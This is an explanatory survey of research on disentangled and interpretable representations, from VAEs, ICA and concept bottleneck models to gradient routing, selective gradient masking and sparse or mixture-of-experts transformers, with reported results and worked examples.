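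The 12,000-model study shows that the inductive biases of ordinary VAEs aren't dependable. All the models had the same architecture, but even runs with the same method, settings and data had very different scores. Some of this variation may come from runs that got stuck in poor solutions, which the theorem doesn't address. In that case, the runs with better scores should also have reached better values of the training objective, but those values didn't reliably identify them. Diffusion models have since scored much higher than VAEs, but a user without labels would still need a way to tell which runs had succeeded.

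Nelson and colleagues show how a specific bias can help identify the factors. They assume that equal changes in a factor produce roughly equal changes in the image. For example, when a white square slides across a black background, each small step changes the same number of pixels. If the square's size also varies, the condition holds only approximately, because the same step changes more pixels for a larger square. Nelson and colleagues prove that if the factors are also independent and non-Gaussian, an autoencoder with perfect reconstruction and a decoder that meets a similar condition will nearly recover them after ICA, up to order and sign.

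To test this, they trained plain autoencoders on four image datasets, varying only the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and then applied ICA. The table gives averages over the datasets. Modularity is high when each latent encodes one factor, explicitness when the latents capture all the information about the factors, and compactness when only one latent encodes each factor.

| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
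|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

ICA greatly improved the plain autoencoder, which was trained without an independence penalty, and gave it the highest modularity. However, the researchers used labels to select the best models, so the comparison shows what each method can achieve, not what a user without labels should expect.

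They also applied ICA to a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells, without using labels to choose the rotation. They then trained a classifier to detect whether a gene had been disrupted, and tested it on unseen batches of images. For all six genes, ICA raised the AUC by 0.004 to 0.025 over whitening alone, and it did better than a random rotation every time. The classifier used decision trees, which split on one unit at a time, so this small gain on real data suggests that ICA found more useful axes.

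Correlated factors are harder to separate because both the VAE penalties and ICA assume the factors are independent. Leemann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Träuble and colleagues in which existing disentanglement methods failed when just two of a dataset's factors were correlated.

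## Using labels and groups to separate factors

Two photographs of the same object in different colours can rule out the rotated latents a and b, which mix size with hue. Both latents would change between the photographs, so an encoder that has to keep one latent the same can't use them. Nobody has to label what the photographs have in common.

Methods differ a lot in how much supervision they need. Some need only information about which samples belong together, and others need factor labels for a hundred images. Concept bottleneck models need a label for every concept in every training example.

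### Groups that share a factor

Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin (2017), in *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder*, trained a VAE on samples sorted into groups, such as photographs grouped by the person they show. Their model, ML-VAE, divides the code into a content part c, which the whole group shares, and a style part sᵢ for each sample. For a group G it maximises

Σᵢ E[log p(xᵢ|c, sᵢ)] − Σᵢ KL(q(sᵢ|xᵢ) ‖ p(sᵢ)) − KL(q(c|G) ‖ p(c))

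The objective penalizes information stored in the style once per photograph, but information stored in the content only once per group. With ten photographs of one person, storing the shape of the face in the content therefore adds a smaller penalty than repeating it in ten styles. Lighting that differs between the photographs has to go into the styles, because the shared content can't represent it.

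To find the group's content, the encoder makes a Gaussian guess from each photograph, and the model multiplies the guesses. For two guesses with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the product is again Gaussian, with

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

μ = σ²(μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂²)

Suppose a sharp photograph gives a mean of 2 with variance 0.25, and a blurred one gives a mean of 1 with variance 1. The product has mean 1.8 and variance 0.2, so it is closer to the sharp photograph's estimate and more certain than either.

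Bouchacourt and colleagues trained ML-VAE on photographs of 48,880 celebrities and tested it on 25,000 others. When they combined one person's content with another's style, the facial features followed the content, while the background and the direction of the face followed the style. They also trained new classifiers to identify people and handwritten digits from either the content or the style. Classifiers using the content did about as well as those using an ordinary VAE's whole code, but the style contained little information about which person or digit was shown.

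Pooling the guesses by averaging their densities instead of multiplying them seemed to let some information about identity into the style, since transferring the style changed facial features.

Groups are easy to collect. The celebrity photographs came from search engines, and ML-VAE worked despite the errors that the researchers left in. But the product gives more weight to guesses with low variance, so one sharp photograph of the wrong person can shift the group's mean a lot. If a third guess in the example had mean −2 and variance 0.25, the group's mean would fall from 1.8 to 0.11. Grouping also doesn't specify which shared property the researchers had in mind. If every photograph of an actor came from the same film set, the model could encode the set as part of the content.

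### Pairs that differ in unknown ways

*Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) used pairs of images labelled with the attribute that had changed, and found that a simple reconstruction constraint could fail to separate the attributes if the features had too many dimensions. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) developed a theory of when matched pairs, ranked pairs and labels for some of the factors guarantee disentanglement.

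Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) dropped the labels in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They used pairs that differ in a few factors, without recording which ones. For example, in two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm, some joints will have moved and others won't.

They prove that such pairs determine the factors, up to order and a separate transformation of each, if the number of changed factors is fixed and known. The factors must be independent and continuous, and a smooth, invertible function must generate the images. For every factor, it must also be possible to find two pairs whose shared factors overlap only in that one. For example, if one pair shares size and hue and another shares size and angle, size is the only factor shared in both pairs. If hue and angle always changed together, no pairs could separate them.

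In practice the number of changes is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it for each pair. It computes the divergence δᵢ between the two images' distributions for each latent i, and treats the latent as shared if δᵢ is below

τ = ½(maxᵢ δᵢ + minᵢ δᵢ)

It then gives both images the same distribution for each shared latent. One version, Ada-GVAE, averages the two means and the two variances, and another version multiplies the two Gaussians, as ML-VAE does. The rest is an ordinary β-VAE.

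With divergences of 0.1, 0.2 and 6, the threshold is 3.05, and only the third latent counts as changed. With 0.1, 2 and 6, the threshold is the same, so the algorithm would miss a real but smaller change in the second latent. Locatello and colleagues say the rule always finds the right number of changes if the encoder is already disentangled, but this claim seems too strong.

The rule still works well. Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 unsupervised VAEs across five datasets. The models trained on pairs were clearly better disentangled, and they were competitive even when the researchers used full labels to choose the best unsupervised models. Results were better when fewer factors changed.

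Pairs also make it possible to recognise a good run without labels, a problem the 12,000-model study left open. Among models trained on pairs, those with lower reconstruction error tended to have better disentanglement and to give more accurate predictions in later tasks. This may be because wrongly treating a latent as shared makes at least one of the two images harder to reconstruct.

Partial information about the groups can be worse than none. A non-adaptive method's performance dropped when it was given only one of the factors that had changed, because it forced the others to be equal. The adaptive method avoids this, but it still assumes that at least one factor stayed the same. The researchers made all the pairs by choosing which factors to change, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary video satisfies this assumption.

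### A hundred labelled images

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, compared two uses for 100 or 1,000 labelled images. One is to train many unsupervised VAEs and use the labels only to choose among them. The other is to add a loss that ties each latent to a factor during training:

−Σⱼ [vⱼ log σ(rⱼ) + (1 − vⱼ) log(1 − σ(rⱼ))]

Here vⱼ is the labelled value of factor j, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, rⱼ is the encoder's mean for latent j, and σ is the logistic function. The loss is lowest when σ(rⱼ) = vⱼ. The unlabelled images still train the VAE in the usual way.

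The study covered more than 52,000 models on four datasets. Even 100 labels were enough to pick out good models using the mutual information gap or the DCI score. Training with the labels beat using them only to select models in 70.5% of comparisons. A network trained on the labelled images alone did worse than the methods that also used unlabelled ones.

The researchers then tested coarse, noisy and incomplete labels. Training on 100 labels still beat selection in 64.8% of comparisons when they reduced each factor to at most five values, and in 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. When they labelled only two of the factors, the two approaches tied at 50.0%. They advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

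A hundred labels cover only 0.01% of dSprites, so labelling takes little work. The computing is more demanding, because the researchers chose each winning model from 36 trained ones. They also tested labels with random errors, which tend to average out. But if a labeller consistently judged bright objects to be larger, training would make the "size" latent respond to brightness.

### Concept bottleneck models

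The most demanding approach requires the network to predict its output from the labelled concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) resizes one layer of a network to have one unit per concept. The part of the network before this layer, g, predicts the concepts ĉ = g(x), and the part after it, f, predicts the target from ĉ. Unlike concept whitening, this method trains the early layers on the concept labels.

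There are three ways to train the model. An independent bottleneck trains g to predict the concepts and f to predict the target from the true concepts. A sequential one trains g first, then trains f on g's predictions. A joint one trains both at once to minimise

target loss + λ · (sum of concept losses)

Koh and colleagues tested all three on 36,369 knee X-rays. The target was arthritis severity, and the ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. They also used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. For X-rays, the table gives the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

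| Model | X-ray error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concept labels but no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The last row shows a network trained with the concept labels as an additional loss. It was the most accurate on birds, so the labels helped and the bottleneck itself lowered accuracy by several points. On X-rays the bottleneck did not lower accuracy, probably because radiologists use these same concepts to grade arthritis.

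People can also correct a bottleneck while using it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can change that concept's value and let f recompute the grade. Replacing two of the ten concepts with their true values lowered the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

Bottlenecks can help with misleading backgrounds too. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint and independent bottlenecks each misclassified 48.2%. A concept such as "black wings" applies to many species, so in training it appeared against many backgrounds.

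This approach requires ten clinical ratings for every X-ray. Needing fewer X-rays can partly offset that work, since the sequential bottleneck matched the standard network with only about a quarter of them. The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. They say that this makes their results for corrected bird concepts optimistic, as does the assumption that experts never misidentify a concept.

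### Leakage

Bottlenecks usually pass on soft values, such as a probability of 0.6 that there is a bone spur, and these can carry information beyond the concept itself. Suppose half the patients have no spur and mild arthritis, a quarter have a spur and moderate arthritis, and a quarter have a spur and severe arthritis. A jointly trained network could output 0, 0.6 and 0.9 for these three groups. If we count anything above 0.5 as a spur, the concept is always right, but its value also reveals the arthritis grade.

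If a radiologist confirms that a patient with moderate arthritis has a spur and changes the value from 0.6 to 1, the diagnosis can go from right to wrong even though the correction is accurate. This happens because the back half of the network has learned to treat high values as a sign of severe arthritis. Something similar may have happened in one of Koh and colleagues' joint models, which was trained with a concept loss weight of only 0.01. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

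*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as the case where a predicted concept has more mutual information with the target than the true concept does:

I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

In the example, the true concept has 1 bit of information about the grade and the soft value has 1.5 bits, so 0.5 bits leak. A difference like this can understate the leakage if the network also misses some spurs, because the legitimate information it loses can offset the leaked information.

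Accuracy on the main task doesn't reveal leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help it predict "male". The paper proposes a score that checks whether learned concepts predict the target better than the true concepts do, starting with the concepts least correlated with the target. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the numbers of features and concepts strongly affect leakage, and that the stability of their measure depends on the classifier used to estimate it. Most of their tests used synthetic data.

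In the example, rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before predicting the target removes the leak, but the network can no longer tell moderate from severe arthritis. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes these rounded, or hard, concepts as an ad hoc limit on information, since each can carry at most one bit. If the concepts don't determine the target, part of a soft bottleneck's accuracy may come from leakage.

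The independent bottleneck has a similar effect without rounding, because f is never trained on soft values and so can't learn a hidden code. On X-rays, it was slightly less accurate than the others before any corrections, but the most accurate after the researchers corrected all ten concepts.

A side channel handles missing concepts explicitly by giving f some features taken directly from the input. Koh and colleagues warn that these features may also include the listed concepts. A radiologist could then remove the bone spur from the bottleneck, but f would still receive information about it through the side channel. To prevent this, they suggest an adversarial loss much like the one that separates biological from technical features of DNA.

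Concept embeddings represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. They were meant to improve accuracy without losing interpretability, but a vector leaves more room for other information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on concept-task leakage, which is the additional information that predicted concepts carry about the target, and inter-concept leakage, which is the additional information they carry about each other.

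| Design | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Embeddings leaked nearly twice as much as the plain bottleneck on both measures, although the comparison used only one random seed. The energy-based model looks almost perfect because it predicts the target from the image rather than from its concepts. Leaking information through the concepts therefore wouldn't improve its predictions, but the concepts don't explain those predictions either.

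### When factors are correlated

Most of the evidence for using groups, pairs or a few labels comes from datasets in which every combination of factors is equally common. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when factors are correlated. They trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision.

Their running example is height and foot length. People can imagine a tall person with small feet, but such people are rare. A VAE whose latents are independent under the prior, with one latent for height and one for foot length, would generate them far too often. Träuble and colleagues prove that when factors are correlated, a disentangled model with such a prior can't fit the data perfectly, while an entangled one can. This is a worse result for disentanglement than the impossibility theorem, which showed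 that infinitely many mixtures of the true factors fit the data as well as the factors themselves.

For example, suppose height and foot length are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8, like the two units in the whitening example. The best disentangled model loses −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.51 nats of log-likelihood per person. There is no loss if the model instead has one latent for overall size, along (1, 1), and one for the difference between height and foot length, along (1, −1).

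For the experiments, Träuble and colleagues chose two factors in each dataset and sampled their values c₁ and c₂ with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α puts the factors on the same scale. A smaller σ, measured relative to the factors' range, gives a stronger correlation. All other factors varied independently. For each version of the data, they trained six kinds of VAE with six settings and five random seeds, or 180 models.

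To measure how entangled two factors were, they used decision trees that predict the factors from the latents. The trees show how important each latent is for each factor. If we link each latent to each factor by its importance and gradually erase the weak links, the score is the threshold at which the two factors stop being connected through shared latents. The table gives average scores. The last column is the median for the uncorrelated pairs of factors at σ = 0.2.

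| Correlated factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Colour and size (Shapes3D) | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| Colour and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.10 |
| Rotation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two joints of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

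On Shapes3D, a strong correlation made size and viewing angle almost five times as entangled as they were without it. The effect was much smaller on the other two datasets. A different score, based on mutual information, rose from 0.14 to 0.34 on dSprites but only from 0.49 to 0.54 on the robot arm, whose two joints were hard to separate even without a correlation.

Of the 180 models trained on strongly correlated size and angle, the one with the best DCI score learned the solution the theory favours. One latent varied along the main line of the correlation, and another varied across it.

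Ordinary disentanglement scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew, partly because they average over all factors and most were still well separated. Even a linear mixture of the factors would get a perfect score on the original β-VAE metric. When the researchers scored only the two correlated factors, DCI revealed the entanglement, but the other scores showed little or no trend. This weakens the earlier finding, based on the mutual information gap, that β-TCVAE could separate correlated pose angles.

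Correlation also made the representations less fair, meaning predictions of one factor depended more on the other. This would matter a great deal if one factor were a person's sex and the other a job qualification.

The models still handled unfamiliar combinations surprisingly well. They could reconstruct large objects at viewing angles that never occurred with large objects in training, and the codes for these images extended the regular grid formed by the training codes. This suggests that the codes mix size and viewing angle in a simple way, which should make the two factors easy to separate afterwards.

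As a first remedy, Träuble and colleagues used a few labels to find the two entangled latents and fitted a linear regression from these latents to the true factors. With 100 labels, about 0.02% of Shapes3D, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2 and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labels, the score at σ = 0.2 was still 0.15, so the stronger correlation did not disappear completely.

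Linear regression fails if the mixture is spread over more than two latents, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order. A small neural network trained on 1,000 labels reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and angle.

The second remedy was to train Ada-GVAE on pairs that differed in one random factor. The new value of a correlated factor still had to fit the correlation, so it usually differed only slightly from the old one. Still, these 360 models were consistently better disentangled, and many had a perfect DCI score however strong the correlation was. As with size and hue, if two latents mixed the correlated factors, a change in one factor alone would change both latents, so training on these pairs rules out such mixing. Results were similar for another 1,020 models trained on pairs in which the researchers could sometimes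 break the correlation.

Paired data is the stronger remedy in these experiments, but it requires images that differ in one correlated factor and agree in the other. A camera can record such pairs as a robot arm moves one joint, but as Träuble and colleagues point out, nobody can photograph the same person with a different sex or race, and those are the cases where fairness matters most. The study also correlated only one pair of factors at a time, with a simple linear relationship.

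If labels for the correlated factors are available throughout training, a better penalty can help. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that minimising mutual information between two parts of a representation can fail when the factors are correlated, even with full labels. It instead minimises conditional mutual information, which is the information the parts share beyond what the labels explain. Suppose one part represents beards and the other neckties, and the two are correlated across all the photographs. Among photographs with the same labels, such as those of men with beards and no neckties, neither part should help predict the other, so the correct representation is not penalised. The method was more robust than ordinary supervised training when the correlation changed between training and testing, but it needs enough examples of the rarer combinations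 to estimate what the parts still share.

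## Gradient masking and sparsity in language models

Concept bottlenecks need too many labels to be practical for the billions of words that language models train on. Gradient routing needs only much coarser labels, which it uses to control which parameters a given piece of text can update. Sparsity constraints need no labels. They limit how many weights or units a model can use, in the hope that each will have a single meaning.

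Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. In each block, attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately through a layer of hidden units. The attention heads and the MLP both read from and add to a shared vector at each position, called the residual stream.

### Routing gradients by label

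In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restrict this with a mask m that depends on the example's label and is 0 or 1 for each unit. They replace a layer's activations z with

m · z + (1 − m) · stop(z)

where stop(z) has the same value as z but passes no gradient back. The layer's output is therefore always z, so the mask doesn't affect the model's predictions. But where m is 0, the example can't change the weights that produce that unit's activation. In the general form, the gradient signal δ at unit v is

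δᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ · δᵤ · ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over the units u that v feeds into, and the example's label sets the weights αᵥᵤ. If the weights are all 1, this is ordinary backpropagation.

Cloud and colleagues first tested the method on an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilds them. They routed digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the other 16. Masking alone might not separate them, because an autoencoder trained on only five of the digits can rebuild the other five quite well. The second half of the code could therefore contain information about a 3 even though it was never trained on one. To discourage this, they added a penalty on the sum of the code's absolute values, which raises the loss when both halves respond to every digit.

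They then trained a new decoder on each half without updating the encoder, much as Elazar and Goldberg trained a new attacker on frozen features. The decoder for the second half could rebuild digits 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Results barely varied over 20 runs.

### California, forests and viruses

The same researchers applied routing to a language model with 303 million parameters. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient to every entry of the residual stream except the first, in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output token most closely aligned with that entry was "California", followed by variants of the word and by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", none of which they had routed. Adding a number to this entry made the model write about California. The entry probably represents something broader than California,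 such as American states.

In their next experiment, they tried to remove knowledge from a language model. They trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, 20% of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added extra units to some layers, routed selected tokens in the forest stories to those units, and deleted the units after training. Brief further training on other stories repaired some of the damage.

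Routing removed more knowledge than filtering (training a new model without the labelled stories) when only some of the forest stories had labels, but filtering was the most robust method when all of them did. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed.

In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general web text, so deletion alone was not selective. They next trained the model briefly on general text, then on two virology documents to see whether the knowledge would return. The loss remained above its original value by 0.182 on virology and 0.032 on general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the calculation lowered the virology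 increase only to 0.171, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

### Why partial labels can be enough

When labels miss some of the unwanted text, routing has an advantage over simply deleting the labelled text, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled examples creates useful features in the reserved region. These features also respond to similar unlabelled examples and improve the predictions for them, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

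We can see this in a model with two parameters. Suppose the correct output for every forest story is 1, and the model outputs r + f, where f is the reserved parameter and both start at 0. Each forest story increases f in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − r − f. Unlabelled stories increase r by the same amount as f, while labelled stories don't change r. If half the stories have labels, f grows twice as fast as r, and learning stops at f = 2/3 and r = 1/3. Deleting f then removes two thirds of what the model learned. With filtering, there would be no f, and the unlabelled half of the stories would eventually raise r to 1.

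Absorption requires both regions to contribute to the same prediction. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which has separate MLPs for forest stories and other stories and uses only one at a time. Unlabelled forest stories went through the MLP for other stories, which had to learn about forests by itself. Deleting the forest MLP removed knowledge of forests only when every forest story had a label.

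### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, mask the gradients of parameters instead of activations. If θ_F are the reserved parameters, θ_R are the rest and g is the ordinary gradient, each training step is

θ_F ← θ_F − η g_F

θ_R ← θ_R − η m g_R

where η is the step size and m is 0 for text labelled as unwanted. Text labelled as wanted passes through the model with θ_F set to zero, so the model learns to work without those parameters. All other text trains the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set θ_F to zero permanently.

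Gradient masking avoids two drawbacks of masking activations. Masking activations changes the gradients that reach earlier layers, and it lets unwanted text update the weights that carry a unit's output back to the residual stream.

Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units for Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model saw 144 million tokens of it. After the reserved parts were deleted, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This ratio, a measure of leakage, stayed below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

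They also measured which parameters the unlabelled text would change. Spanish text mostly affected the reserved parameters, as absorption predicts. But the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so gradient size can't fully explain the low leakage.

A more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. An automatic classifier labelled whole articles, so some biology remained in articles on other subjects. The researchers compared their method with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

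Selective masking made the model worse at biology than either filter did, while its performance on related subjects was between that of the two filtered models. On general subjects it was slightly worse than an unfiltered model, a loss equivalent to wasting about 5% of the training compute (6% in the paper's introduction). The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general subjects because they used the same total compute but less of it on biology.

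Next, Shilov and colleagues trained each model on biology again and counted the steps it took to match the unfiltered model. The model treated with RMU, a post-hoc method that corrupts a trained model's representations of unwanted text, took only 50 steps. The weakly filtered model took 325, and the strictly filtered and selectively masked models each took 350, so masking slowed relearning about as much as filtering did. The masked model's lower general ability may account for part of its resistance. In the later stages of relearning, it behaved like a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early to match its general performance.

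These experiments measured prediction loss on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, because the models were too small to do meaningfully well on tests of dangerous abilities. The researchers also expect that a user could restore some of the missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt.

### Modules that operators can switch on and off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects and larger models. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small MLP for each restricted subject beside the main MLP in every block. Text on a restricted subject updates that subject's modules. Operators can later switch on only the modules that a user is allowed to use.

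AE Studio, where most of the researchers work, describes an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. With different modules switched on, it matched five models trained separately on filtered data. LoRA, a common technique that trains small add-on matrices, also isolated the restricted subjects, so gradient routing isn't the only way to isolate them.

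*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* compares GRAM with five filtered models, each trained on the general data and at most one restricted subject. GRAM's four modules allow 16 combinations, so matching these five models doesn't show how well GRAM works for someone who needs several subjects at once.

Removal became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. This supports the trend that Shilov and colleagues saw in much smaller models. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in its production models and is not sure it ever will.

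### Superposition

Gradient routing determines which region learns about biology, but a single unit in that region may still respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

Two units can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which the next layer can remove by setting negative values to zero. When two concepts are present, both of their readings drop to 0.5. Overlap therefore does little harm if concepts rarely occur together, but units have to respond to more than one concept. Whitening and rotation can't undo this, because a layer with two units can have only two perpendicular axes.

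One early attempt to discourage superposition changed the activation function in a transformer's MLP layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest values getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each value by its share. If one of four units has the value 4 and the others are 0, SoLU leaves the first at about 3.8. If all four have the value 4, it reduces each to 1. Representing a concept with one strong unit therefore preserves the signal better than spreading it over many.

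Anthropic reported that in randomized and blinded tests, SoLU significantly increased the share of MLP units that seemed to match an understandable concept, with little or no loss in performance. But there was also evidence that SoLU made some features clearer by hiding others, which became even harder to interpret. This is plausible because SoLU shrinks weak activations without removing them, so later layers could still use the information they hold.

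### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections between units while training small transformers on Python code. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also set three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network. With so few connections, spreading a concept over many units uses up weights that the model needs elsewhere.

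They measured the effect on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other unit fixed at its average value. A circuit consists of nodes, which are individual units or the points where they read from and write to the residual stream, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between nodes. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the model did depend on the circuit.

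The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that this average would shrink in a long list, causing the model to fail to recognize a nested list. The model did fail, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit, and it suggests that the dense models may use a similar method.

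Interpreting each of the three circuits in detail took about a day of work, and the chosen tasks looked simple. Even these circuits were not completely separate from the rest of the model. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to other parts of the network. Circuits for more complex tasks often used units with several meanings, though less so than in dense models.

Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of parameters fixed made it less capable. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

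They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that convert activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type and converted that change through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment with colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect.

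*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

Limiting activations may require less compute. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) keeps only the most active units in each MLP, and its main model scored 0.866 on an automated measure of how interpretable single units are. The study also found that moderately wider layers can offset the performance lost to extreme sparsity.

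### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts replaces a block's MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and a learned router chooses a few of them for each token. If fⱼ is expert j and ωⱼ is the weight the router gives it, the output is

y = Σⱼ ωⱼ fⱼ(x)

where most of the weights ωⱼ are zero. Developers use this design mainly because it saves computation, but it also makes a layer wide while keeping few of its units active. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) builds on this to make units easier to interpret. Its model, MoE-X, also sets negative activations inside each expert to zero, which makes the experts themselves sparse.

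Other designs, such as MONET and MxD, use hundreds of thousands of tiny experts so that each can specialize in one feature. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, that having so many experts can leave some underused. They also note that most language models designed for interpretability have been small or medium-sized.

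Ordinary mixtures of experts may already provide some of the benefit. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested how well a classifier could detect a concept from only a few units. Units in experts consistently had fewer meanings than units in dense MLPs, and the difference grew when the router chose a smaller share of the experts. They also used an automatic method to interpret hundreds of experts, and found that most specialized in a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than in a broad field like biology or a particular word.

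This is more encouraging for large models than the results on sparse weights, because mixtures of experts are already the dominant design at that scale. But an expert with fewer meanings may still have more than one, and researchers still have to work out its role after training.

### Naming knowledge before or after training

Gradient routing suits developers who know in advance what they want to isolate. They can delete the reserved region and measure what the model has lost, without understanding any of the region's units. The method doesn't help with an ability that nobody thought to label, and it leaves the rest of the network as hard to interpret as before. Sparsity can reveal mechanisms that nobody was looking for, such as averaging brackets, but it doesn't guarantee that a concept of interest will have its own unit or expert.

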